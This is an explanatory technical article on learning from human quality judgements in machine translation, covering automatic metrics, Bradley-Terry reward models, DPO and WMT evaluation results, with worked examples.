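# Learning from Human Quality Judgements: Direct Training, Automatic Metrics and Reward Models

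## Three uses of a human quality judgement

A human quality judgement is a person's verdict on text that a machine has produced, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer. Developers rely on these verdicts because most inputs have more acceptable outputs than an answer key could list. For a long time, they used the verdicts mainly to decide which system was better. Developers now also use them to improve systems. They can use the same verdict to develop a program that measures quality, to develop a model that supplies the training signal, or to train the system directly.

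A German sentence from a collection of TED talks begins "Ich hielt meinen üblichen Vortrag" and then describes a woman looking at the speaker and saying "Mhmm. Mhmm." One machine translation begins "I thought my usual talk" and drops one "Mhmm", while another begins "I gave my usual talk" and keeps both. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, showed this pair to university students fluent in German and English and asked which translation they preferred, if either. Every student who judged the pair chose the second translation.

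### Where the verdict can go

Suppose an engineer is building an automatic metric, a program that scores translations without having to ask people each time. The students' verdict can serve as a test item, which the metric passes if it gives "I gave my usual talk" the higher score. Testing a metric on many such items is called meta-evaluation. BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a human-written reference text, uses human verdicts only for this testing. Newer metrics such as COMET are neural networks, and their makers also train them on human scores. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) trained the open-weights language model Gemma 3 to output a predicted human score. None of this changes the translations or the systems that produced them.

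A second engineer wants a better translation system. In this work the system goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the model that produces the outputs and that training changes. A policy assigns a probability to an output $y$ given an input $x$, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_j \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, there are $30{,}000^{100}$ possible outputs, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. People can judge only a tiny fraction of them, and a user of a translation service normally sees just one. A reward model is one way to deal with this shortage of judgements. An engineer fits it to the outputs that people did judge, uses it to score the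 policy's new outputs, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

The engineer can also use the judgements without a scorer. The simplest way is to train the policy on the preferred version, "I gave my usual talk", as if a translator had written it, and discard the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) keeps both versions and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Or the engineer can use the judgements only to select a system, without any training. The students' 400 pairs came from two systems, one built on general text and one adapted to talks. But these pairs would be a poor basis for comparing the systems, because the researchers had picked the pairs whose automatic scores differed most.

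| Use | What changes | What stays fixed | Can it score new outputs? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric | The metric | The systems and their judged outputs | Yes | Scores agree with people on fixed outputs |
| Reward model | The reward model, then the policy | The judged outputs, then the reward model | Yes, and training depends on it | People find the policy's new outputs better |
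| Direct training | The policy | The judged outputs and the verdicts | Not with a separate scorer | People find the policy's new outputs better |
| Direct selection | Nothing | The candidate systems | No, a new candidate needs new verdicts | People find the chosen system's outputs better |

Metrics and reward models look almost alike internally, and both take a text and return a number. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that two research communities have been working on the same problem in different vocabularies, with fewer than 10% of their citations going to each other's work. To show the overlap, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard items of a reward model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people had rated higher. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right on 86% of items,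 compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B, the two best language models on that set. From Chinese into English, it was right on only 59%, compared with 77% and 76% for those two models. The older metric was therefore competitive in some cases, but nobody had included it as a baseline.

Metrics and reward models differ in the last column of the table. An engineer tests a metric on outputs that already exist, but a reward model has to be right about outputs that appear after people have given their verdicts, because its own scores pushed the policy towards them. Good agreement on a fixed test set is fairly weak evidence that a reward model will manage this. Gehrmann cites several studies in which benchmark scores for reward models failed to track the quality of the policies they trained. Metrics and reward models also cover different things because they serve different purposes.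 Most metrics measure a narrow aspect of quality under a public definition, while a reward model for a chatbot must score many kinds of task and often encodes one company's rules about what to refuse.

### The forms a judgement takes

The students compared translations. Kreutzer and colleagues had another group give each translation a rating, which is a score on a fixed scale, in this case from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Scales vary widely. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used 0 to 100 in its 2020 evaluation, and *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used 0 to 6 alongside it, with 6 for perfect meaning and grammar and 0 for nonsense.

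Ratings and comparisons lose different information. A rating places an output on an absolute scale, but one person's 3 may be another's 4. Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, which is called standardising. No such correction exists for comparisons. Comparisons do not require people to use a scale, but they do not show whether both outputs were good or both were bad, and they are hard to make when the outputs differ by only a few words. Researchers can turn ratings of outputs for the same input into comparisons by treating the higher-rated output as the winner, but they cannot recover the original ratings from comparisons. There is less evidence than one might expect for the common belief that people agree more when comparing outputs than when rating them.

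Neither format records what was wrong. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence saying that Portuguese food is the best in the world, translated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." The example rating is 0.7, while an annotator marking errors would record a major accuracy error on "worst" and a minor fluency error on "are".

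Marks of the second sort follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators highlight each error and label its type and severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or sits in an important part of the text. A minor error is one a reader would notice without being misled. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weights that most later work on translation uses:

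| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (too garbled to pick out single errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

The score of a segment, usually a sentence, is the sum of its error weights, averaged over annotators. Annotators mark at most the five worst errors, so scores range from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The Portuguese example scores 5 + 1 = 6.

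Freitag and colleagues held the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and settled on 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems against the power to tell systems apart. They were choosing weights for evaluation, so a non-translation should not automatically count 25 times as much as a clumsy phrase when the weights become training penalties. When Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on these marks in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, they cut the weight of a non-translation from 25 to 5. Because the marks don't depend on the weights, anyone can reweight an annotated corpus without going back to the annotators.

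The MQM guidelines estimate that detailed annotation costs about one US dollar per segment with three annotators, though the figure varies widely. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a lighter scheme that keeps the highlighting and the severities, drops the error types and adds an overall score. Both schemes remain in use. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) had professional annotators work from guidelines adapted from the 2021 guidelines, and also used lighter annotations from WMT's 2025 evaluation in 14 language pairs.

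Feedback from users of a working product is cheaper to collect. They may correct an output, which suggests that something was wrong with it, or copy it unchanged, which suggests that it was good enough. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected both explicit and implicit feedback at eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers gave some 148,000 star ratings to about 69,000 titles. Separately, the researchers kept 164,065 cases in which a shopper had typed a Spanish query and clicked on a translated title, and they scored each title by the share of its words that appeared in the query.

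Using clicks as a training signal for translation quality requires assuming that shoppers are content with titles that use their own words. Under this assumption, a title loses credit for translating "lock" as *cerradura* if the shopper searched for *candado*, although both words mean lock. Star ratings can also mislead, because a shopper who gives a translation one star may be annoyed with the product, the picture or the delivery. The ratings turned out to be too unreliable to improve the system, while the click-based scores did improve it.

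### From verdicts to training: fine-tuning and the Bradley-Terry model

Training on verdicts rarely starts from nothing. Developers first take a model that has learned from a large body of general text and give it supervised fine-tuning: further training on examples of good outputs for the task. For each input $x$ with a good output $y$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is the same as making that output more probable. The result usually serves as the starting model for whatever comes next. Human verdicts can enter already at this stage, as a filter that decides which outputs count as good. The catch is that supervised fine-tuning has no use for a bad example. "I thought my usual talk" simply drops out of the data, along with whatever a model might have learned from it.

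To learn from a rejected output, one needs a rule that connects verdicts to scores. With ratings the rule is ordinary regression: choose the scoring model so that the squared difference between its score and the human rating is small on average. A comparison supplies no number to aim at. The usual answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that people prefer A to B at $p_A / (p_A + p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the form that Lambert (2025) uses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

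$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If "I gave my usual talk" scores 1.2 and "I thought my usual talk" scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people will choose the first sentence about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

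Fitting works in the opposite direction, from verdicts to scores. For each comparison the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. With the scores above, it is 0.31 if the person chose "I gave" and 1.31 if the person chose "I thought", so less expected verdicts change the scores more. If 73 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting difference is about 1. If all of them do, as with the students, that pair alone has no best fit, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. The scores stay bounded because a single network has to fit all the pairs at once, and because developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

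Two properties of the model matter for everything built on it. First, it gives every output one number and so treats disagreement as noise around a shared scale. When people split evenly over two translations, the model represents the split the same way whether the translations are equally good or two camps hold firm, opposite views. Second, only differences between scores affect its predictions. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction, and since people compare outputs for the same input, one can even add a different constant for each input. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent and shows that they lead to the same best policy. This ambiguity is therefore harmless for training a policy, but it would be a defect in an automatic metric, because an evaluator averages scores over many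 inputs, and comparisons alone don't determine how a score of 2 on one sentence relates to a score of 2 on another.

### Two senses of "direct"

Researchers often use "direct" in one of two senses when they describe learning from human judgements. In the first sense, training is direct if it doesn't replace human judgements with an automatic metric. Much early work on reinforcement learning for translation was not direct in this sense, since its reward was BLEU or a similar metric computed against reference texts. In the second sense, training is direct if the policy learns from the judgements without a separate reward model. DPO takes its name from this sense. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls DPO's use of preference data "more direct" than the standard pipeline for this reason, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents the lack of a reward model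 as DPO's defining feature.

A method can be direct in either sense without being direct in the other. Using a reward model fitted to human ratings is direct in that the signal comes from people rather than a metric, but indirect in that the policy learns from the fitted model rather than from the ratings themselves.

| Training signal | No metric in place of people | No separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
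| DPO on people's comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model fitted to human ratings | Yes | No |
| BLEU computed afresh for each output | No | Yes |
| Reward model fitted to BLEU scores | No | No |

The study with the students includes every row except DPO. Kreutzer and colleagues call a score computed against reference texts a "simulated direct reward", so "direct" must mean that nobody had to fit an estimator. Similarly, if a program rather than a person decides which output in each DPO pair is better, the method is unchanged and still has no separate reward model, but it no longer learns from people's judgements.

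Learned metrics make it harder to separate automatic metrics from reward models. MetricX is an automatic metric, but it predicts human judgements, so an engineer who trains a policy on its scores is in effect using it as a reward model. *Bridging the Gap* notes that the developers of COMET and similar metrics did not set out to improve generation, though others later used some of these metrics to do so. Zhang and colleagues class such training as an indirect use of MQM data. That seems right, because the human judgements behind the metric were made on the outputs of other systems, to find out which of those systems was best.

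## Automatic metrics and how their agreement with people is measured

The simplest metrics need no training. BLEU, which dates from 2002, matches sequences of one to four words against the reference text. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with no sequence credited more often than the reference contains it. For an output of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

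$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor is a brevity penalty. Without it, an output could score well by containing only a few words that are sure to match.

Suppose the reference for the TED sentence is "I gave my usual talk". The faulty "I thought my usual talk" shares four of its five words with the reference, while "I delivered my standard speech", a good translation, shares only two. The faulty version also shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so $p_4 = 0$ and its BLEU score is zero unless the program smooths the counts. BLEU is therefore unreliable for single sentences, and its developers tested it on whole systems.

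ROUGE, a family of metrics introduced in 2004 for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference the summary covers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts word pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Later metrics match words less strictly. chrF counts sequences of characters, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less than a wrong word does. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare vectors that a language model computes for each word, so "speech" can get credit for matching "talk".

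COMET, which learns from human scores, takes three inputs: the source sentence, the translation and a reference text. A multilingual language model turns each into a vector, and further layers turn the vectors into one number. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, write the training objective of COMET and similar metrics as a mean squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(M(\text{src}, \text{mt}, \text{ref}) - h\right)^2\right]$$

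where $M$ is the metric's score and $h$ is the human rating. If one person gives a translation 60 and another gives it 80, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 70. The metric thus learns an average opinion, and noise in the ratings goes straight into its target.

MetricX also learns to predict ratings, but uses a larger model. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained the 2025 version, which has 12 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used standardised ratings. The second used a mix of MQM scores and raw ratings rescaled to MQM's 0 to 25 range, with each example labelled by type of score. Tan and Monz note that MetricX's developers found that standardising ratings improved agreement with people on single translations but could reduce it on whole systems.

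Some metrics, such as CometKiwi, score a translation using only the source and the translation, without a reference. This is called quality estimation. Another method, LLM-as-a-judge, requires no fitting to ratings, because the developer asks a general-purpose language model for a score.

### Three measures on one small table

An example with invented numbers shows how researchers measure agreement. A person and a metric have each scored five translations of the same sentence from 0 to 100.

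| Translation | Person | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 81 |
| B | 85 | 84 |
| C | 80 | 87 |
| D | 75 | 78 |
| E | 20 | 20 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. With $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ for the two averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

Both columns average 70. The person's scores differ from that average by 20, 15, 10, 5 and −50, and the metric's by 11, 14, 17, 8 and −50. The products of the paired deviations sum to 3,140, and the squared deviations sum to 3,250 for the person and 3,170 for the metric. So $r = 3{,}140 / \sqrt{3{,}250 \times 3{,}170} \approx 0.98$, which is close to the maximum of 1.

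Kendall correlation depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Five translations form ten pairs. The metric orders seven of them as the person does and reverses the other three (A and B, A and C, and B and C). Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs: $(7 - 3)/10 = 0.4$.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 70%. When there are no ties, it carries the same information as Kendall's $\tau$, because accuracy equals $(\tau + 1)/2$. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a $\tau$ of 0.

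Translation E accounts for almost all of the gap between 0.98 and 0.4. Without it, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.20, and the metric orders only three of the remaining six pairs correctly. This metric can separate a broken translation from usable ones, but it orders the usable ones no better than chance.

Real data also contain ties. Under MQM, every error-free translation scores exactly 0, while a neural metric that outputs decimals almost never produces two equal scores. WMT's segment-level measure therefore credits a metric for predicting ties correctly and treats score differences below a fitted threshold as ties, a procedure called tie calibration. This changes the baseline, so percentages with and without tie calibration are not comparable. In Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, a metric that gave all translations of a sentence the same score reached 42.9%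 on WMT's 2024 English-to-German data, because people had given equal scores to about that share of the pairs. The best metric reached 54.2%.

### Why systems are easier to rank than single outputs

The same measures apply to whole translation systems. An evaluator averages each system's human scores and metric scores over a test set, then compares the two sets of averages. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) defines system-level pairwise accuracy as the fraction of system pairs that the metric orders the same way people do. Accuracy can be far higher for systems than for single segments. On the MQM data from WMT's 2022 evaluation, Tan and Monz report that their largest model ordered 91.2% of system pairs correctly but reached 58.9% on single segments, with tie calibration. GPT-4, prompted for scores, reached 89.8% and 55.6%.

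Averaging explains most of the gap. Suppose system X is better than system Y by the same small margin on every sentence, and the metric's score difference on a sentence equals that margin plus a random error. If the error's standard deviation is five times the margin, and errors are normally distributed and independent across sentences, the chance that the average over $n$ sentences favours X is

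$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(0.2\sqrt{n}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one sentence this is 58%. For 25 sentences it is 84%, and for 100 it is 98%. A metric that is barely better than guessing about one translation can thus be an excellent guide to which system to use.

The calculation assumes that the metric's errors cancel out. If a metric consistently overrates one system's style, a larger test set only makes the wrong answer look more certain. This bias can arise when developers have tuned a translation system on the metric. Lavie and colleagues recomputed the 2025 results using only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way. COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed.

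*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, September 2026) tested three leading metrics that need no reference translation, to find out which could best choose among candidate translations. It rescored 25,824 translations that people had judged for WMT's 2025 evaluation. The translations came from 37 systems and covered seven language pairs.

| Metric | Pairwise accuracy, single segments | Pearson correlation, human-best candidates | Kendall correlation, systems |
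|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 58.3% | 0.495 | 0.29 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 56.6% | 0.071 | 0.17 |
| xCOMET-XL | 55.9% | 0.166 | 0.12 |

The middle column covers only the translation that people rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs, and shows how well the metric's scores tracked the human ratings of these translations. Their average human rating was between 83 and 99 out of 100, depending on the language pair. Correlations tend to shrink when the range is this narrow, as the correlation did in the invented table without translation E. But a developer choosing among several good candidates is working in this range, where two of the three metrics provided almost no information. In the last column, even the agreement over systems was weak, which is a reason not to rely too much on averages.

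Whether 58% is a poor result depends on how well people agree with each other, and the evidence on this is mixed. Tan and Monz cite Kendall correlations of 0.2 to 0.45 between annotators on MQM data, which would correspond to 60% to 72% accuracy if there were no ties. Tencent's Hunyuan team found less agreement in *Hy-MT3* (2026). Ten annotators with degrees in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and experts then revised and averaged their scores to make a gold standard. On average, the annotators ordered just 54.7% of pairs the same way as the gold standard, and the best annotator reached 61.3%, even though their own scores had gone into it. Some of the apparent metric error on single segments is therefore noise in the human judgements, since a second person would often order the same two translations differently.

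### Correlating score differences

Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart two human ratings are. A pair that people rated 90 and 89 counts as much as a pair they rated 90 and 20, so many trivial disagreements can outweigh a few serious ones. Pearson correlation takes the size of the difference into account, but the usual ways of applying it to single segments have problems. If researchers compute it separately for each source sentence and average the results, each correlation is based on only a few scores. If they pool all translations instead, a metric's correlation rises if it predicts which source sentences are hard to translate, which doesn't help in choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

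Dilanni and Deutsch proposed a compromise that they call Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For every source sentence, take each pair of translations and compute the difference between their human scores and between their metric scores. Then pool the differences from all sentences and compute a single Pearson correlation:

$$\text{PDP} = r\left(\{m_{is} - m_{js}\},\; \{h_{is} - h_{js}\}\right)$$

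Here $s$ runs over source sentences, and $i$ and $j$ over the systems that translated them. The formula includes each pair of systems in both orders, so their order does not affect the result.

The invented example can be extended with a second sentence, which all five systems translate almost perfectly. The human scores are 98, 97, 96, 95 and 94, and the metric scores are 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94. The metric ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order, but the differences are tiny. The average of the two sentences' Pearson correlations is about −0.01, and average pairwise accuracy is 35%. PDP is still 0.97, because the second sentence adds almost nothing to the pooled differences. PDP suits someone who mainly wants to catch serious failures, but not someone choosing between excellent translations. A single system can also easily distort PDP, which falls to 0.12 without system E.

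Dilanni and Deutsch argued for PDP with several tests on MQM data. One used a metric deliberately limited to the translation, without the source or reference, so it couldn't measure whether the meaning was right. On the 2024 English-to-German data, this metric ranked 6th of 26 under WMT's tie-calibrated accuracy and 16th under PDP. Another test treated repeat human annotations of the 2023 English-to-German data as metrics. They ranked first and second under PDP, but fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics.

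They also built an artificial metric for each MQM error category, based only on the human-marked errors in that category. The PDP scores of these metrics correlated with the average weight of the errors (a rank correlation of 0.74), while their accuracy scores correlated more with the number of errors (0.66) than with the weight (0.30). This shows that PDP reflects the MQM weights, but not that those weights are right.

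### Where metrics stand: the 2025 and 2026 evaluations

WMT runs the main public comparison of translation metrics. In 2025 it covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each, and used source texts that the organisers had chosen to be hard to translate. To measure how well metrics rank systems, it used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how certain each ranking is. For each pair of systems, this measure takes the p-value for the difference in human scores and the p-value for the difference in metric scores, and credits the metric with one minus the gap between them. If human scores clearly favour system X (p = 0.01) and metric scores do too (p = 0.03), the credit is 0.98. If human scores don't separate the systems (p = 0.5) but metric scores clearly favour X (p = 0.01), the credit is 0.51.

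Lavie and colleagues report these averages over the 14 language pairs with reference texts:

| Metric | How it works | Systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Vector similarity to reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
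| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Fitted to human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Fitted to human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Language models agreed best with people when ranking systems, but simple comparisons with a reference did better on single segments. The organisers called this surprising, because trained metrics had done better in recent years. They tried replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy, and the system rankings barely changed. Other possible causes are the harder and longer texts, the smaller number of segments and the wider range of languages. Coarse scoring may also have hurt the language models on single segments, because a model that scores in round numbers gives many translations the same score, and tie calibration can add ties but not break them.

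The good result for chrF and BLEU depended on good references. Their system-level agreement with people was about 0.15 lower in language pairs where human evaluators ranked the reference translation near the middle than in pairs where they ranked it first. Several systems wrote their Serbian translations in the wrong script, and annotators scored these below 10 out of 100. The organisers tested how well each metric could flag such failures, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flagged translations that were in fact failures. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%.

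The 2026 results were quite different. *Hy-MT3* reproduces figures from the official findings that cover eight language pairs and use PDP for single segments. Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted without a reference, scored 0.736 on segments, compared with 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.601 for chrF. It also scored higher on systems, with 0.924 compared with 0.862 for COMET-22 and 0.890 for chrF. Tencent's own metric, TransRubric, which runs on the same Gemini model, scored slightly higher than Gemini alone on segments (0.744) and slightly lower on systems (0.920).

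In 2026, a prompted model agreed with people better than the standard fitted metrics did, under conditions close to practical use, where good references are scarce. This doesn't establish that language models have overcome their weakness on single segments, because too much changed at once. The models were newer, and the measure changed from accuracy to PDP, which gives more weight to large errors. The references changed too. According to the task description from WMT (2026), they came from post-edited machine translations or from automatic generation and selection, whereas in 2025 professional translators had written them from scratch. Since chrF and BLEU depend on the reference, that change alone could have lowered their agreement with people.

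### ReMedy: a metric built like a reward model

COMET and MetricX learn to predict ratings. Tan and Monz instead trained a metric on preferences, using the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use for reward models. They converted ratings from past WMT data into comparisons and, to keep some of the information that this discards, added a margin equal to the difference in ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) - (h^+ - h^-)\right)$$

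Here $x$ is the source, with the reference if there is one, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse translations, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ are their human ratings. Suppose the model scores the better translation one point higher. With no margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, it is 0.69, the same as the loss for two equal scores without a margin. Training therefore widens the score gap further for pairs that people rated far apart.

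The plain loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not stop all scores from drifting upwards. In an early version with 2 billion parameters, the average score reached 17. Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3. The average fell to 1.3, system-level accuracy on the 2022 data rose from 79.6% to 90.9%, and segment-level accuracy rose from 52.2% to 54.9%. Adding the margin then raised segment-level accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered system-level accuracy by 1.1 points, so most of the improvement over the plain loss came from keeping the scores in range.

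Learning from preferences seems to work better than predicting ratings, though the gain on single translations is smaller than expected from the argument about noisy ratings. The fairest comparison is between the small version of ReMedy and COMET-22, which build on the same language model. The small ReMedy reached 85.8% on systems and 55.4% on segments, compared with COMET-22's 82.8% and 54.5%. The 9-billion-parameter ReMedy clearly beat the 13-billion-parameter MetricX on systems (91.2% to 85.0%), but the two were nearly equal on segments (58.9% to 58.8%).

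Tan and Monz evaluated ReMedy as a metric, but it is in effect a reward model, and they also used it as one. They took an existing set of candidate translations for each source and scored them with ReMedy instead of xCOMET. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model on the resulting preferences, using a method related to DPO. On the 2022 test set, this model scored 29.8 on BLEU and 85.9 on COMET-22, compared with 28.6 and 85.6 for the model trained on xCOMET's preferences. These gains are small, and only automatic metrics measured them. No people judged the new translations, so the experiment leaves open whether training with ReMedy produces translations that people find better, which is the standard that matters for a reward model.

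The two kinds of model also still differ in purpose. Comparisons determine scores only relative to other outputs for the same input, but a metric's score sometimes has to be meaningful on its own. One of WMT's 2026 tasks, for instance, is to decide whether a single translation is free of errors and fit to publish, which can't be established by showing that it is better than an alternative.

A reward model also usually has to score a policy's new outputs without a reference. ReMedy can run without one, though its average accuracy on the 2022 data drops by about 1.5 points. But on a collection of artificial errors, the reference-free version was nearly useless at detecting output in the wrong language, with a correlation of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. That error may be rare in the outputs an evaluator sees, but a policy in training could produce it often if the scores did not penalize it.

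### Cheap and repeatable, but unevenly validated

Despite these weaknesses, translation research probably couldn't do without metrics. A developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a system in a week, and human evaluation is too slow for that. Even at WMT, a second set of human annotations for the 2025 task arrived too late for the full analysis. For their 2026 work, Kanojia and colleagues ran each of three metrics on about 80,000 candidate documents.

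Metrics are also repeatable. BLEU gives the same score every time it is run on the same translations with the same settings. Human scores vary more. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. Ten runs of TransRubric varied by 3.3 points, so metrics based on language models have less of this advantage. Repeatable scores let researchers build shared knowledge of what a difference in score means. Pooling the 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues found that a gap of 3.0 points on BLEU, or 0.017 on COMET-22, gives 80% confidence that human annotators would also find a significant difference. They add that such figures don't replace significance tests or human evaluation. Similarly, WMT's *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) was based on metrics alone and carried a warning that the official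 human ranking would replace it.

The strongest complaint against this field is about how researchers validate metrics. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) compared the original validations of well-known metrics and found that they used different tasks, datasets and correlation measures. BLEU's validation used Pearson correlation on Chinese-to-English translation systems, while ROUGE's used three correlation measures on news summaries from 2001 to 2003. Both found good agreement with human judgements, but the figures can't be compared, and they are little evidence of how well either metric works on other kinds of text.

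Later tests of ROUGE support this. Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that on news summaries, ROUGE-4 agreed best with people and ROUGE-1, the most popular variant, agreed least. Cohan and Goharian (2016) favoured ROUGE-3 for summaries of scientific articles. Peyrard and colleagues (2017) found ROUGE-1 best on another dataset. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) computed confidence intervals for such correlations in summarisation and found them wide, so some of these contradictions may be due to chance.

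WMT's shared task answers part of the complaint, because every metric scores the same outputs and the data are public, but it doesn't settle how to combine results. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of matched quality in different languages and found that the scores were biased between languages, so an average over languages can disagree with human judgement. People can also interpret the shared task's results differently. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's developers describe a test on 24,000 human-annotated segments in ten languages, in which language models clearly beat xCOMET and a variant of BLEU on single segments. They present this as confirming WMT's 2025 findings, although those findings mostly showed the opposite on single segments. They still had a sound basis for choosing a language model as their metric, because they had tested it on their own annotated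 translations.

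## Choosing between systems by human ratings

The simplest direct use of human judgements is to choose between finished systems, without any training. People rate each system's outputs, and the system with the best ratings is chosen. Researchers treat human evaluation as the standard that automatic metrics have to match, but they often skip it. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 ACL conferences in computational linguistics and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

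### How WMT ranks translation systems

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how WMT ranked 60 translation systems in 2025. The budget didn't cover human ratings for every system, so WMT first used automatic metrics to choose about 18 for each language pair. Eight places went to the best open-weights systems with at most 20 billion parameters, and the rest to the best remaining systems of any kind. Systems that weren't chosen kept their metric rank as their official result.

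Professional translators then rated the outputs, mostly with Error Span Annotation, the lighter alternative to MQM, which ends with a score from 0 to 100. The organisers had them rate only the half of the test set where the systems' translations differed most. Each translation received two ratings. Every annotator also rated one shared set of passages so that the organisers could measure how strict and reliable each person was.

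A system's human score is its average over all passages. To decide whether a gap between two systems is real, the organisers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the score difference on each passage, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones favour one system. Systems that the test can't separate share a range of ranks. These are some of the results from English into Egyptian Arabic, where a metric rank of 1 is the best:

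| System | Human score | Official rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 78.5 | 1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 4 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8 | 5–6 | 7.0 |
| Claude 4 | 55.7 | 5–6 | 7.8 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 11–16 | 1.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, the system that ranked first on metrics, scored 3.2 out of 100. This is an extreme case, and from English into Chinese it came close to the top. But it ranked first on metrics in every language pair except one, while people put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the rankings differ because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it on scores from metrics closely related to those used in the ranking.

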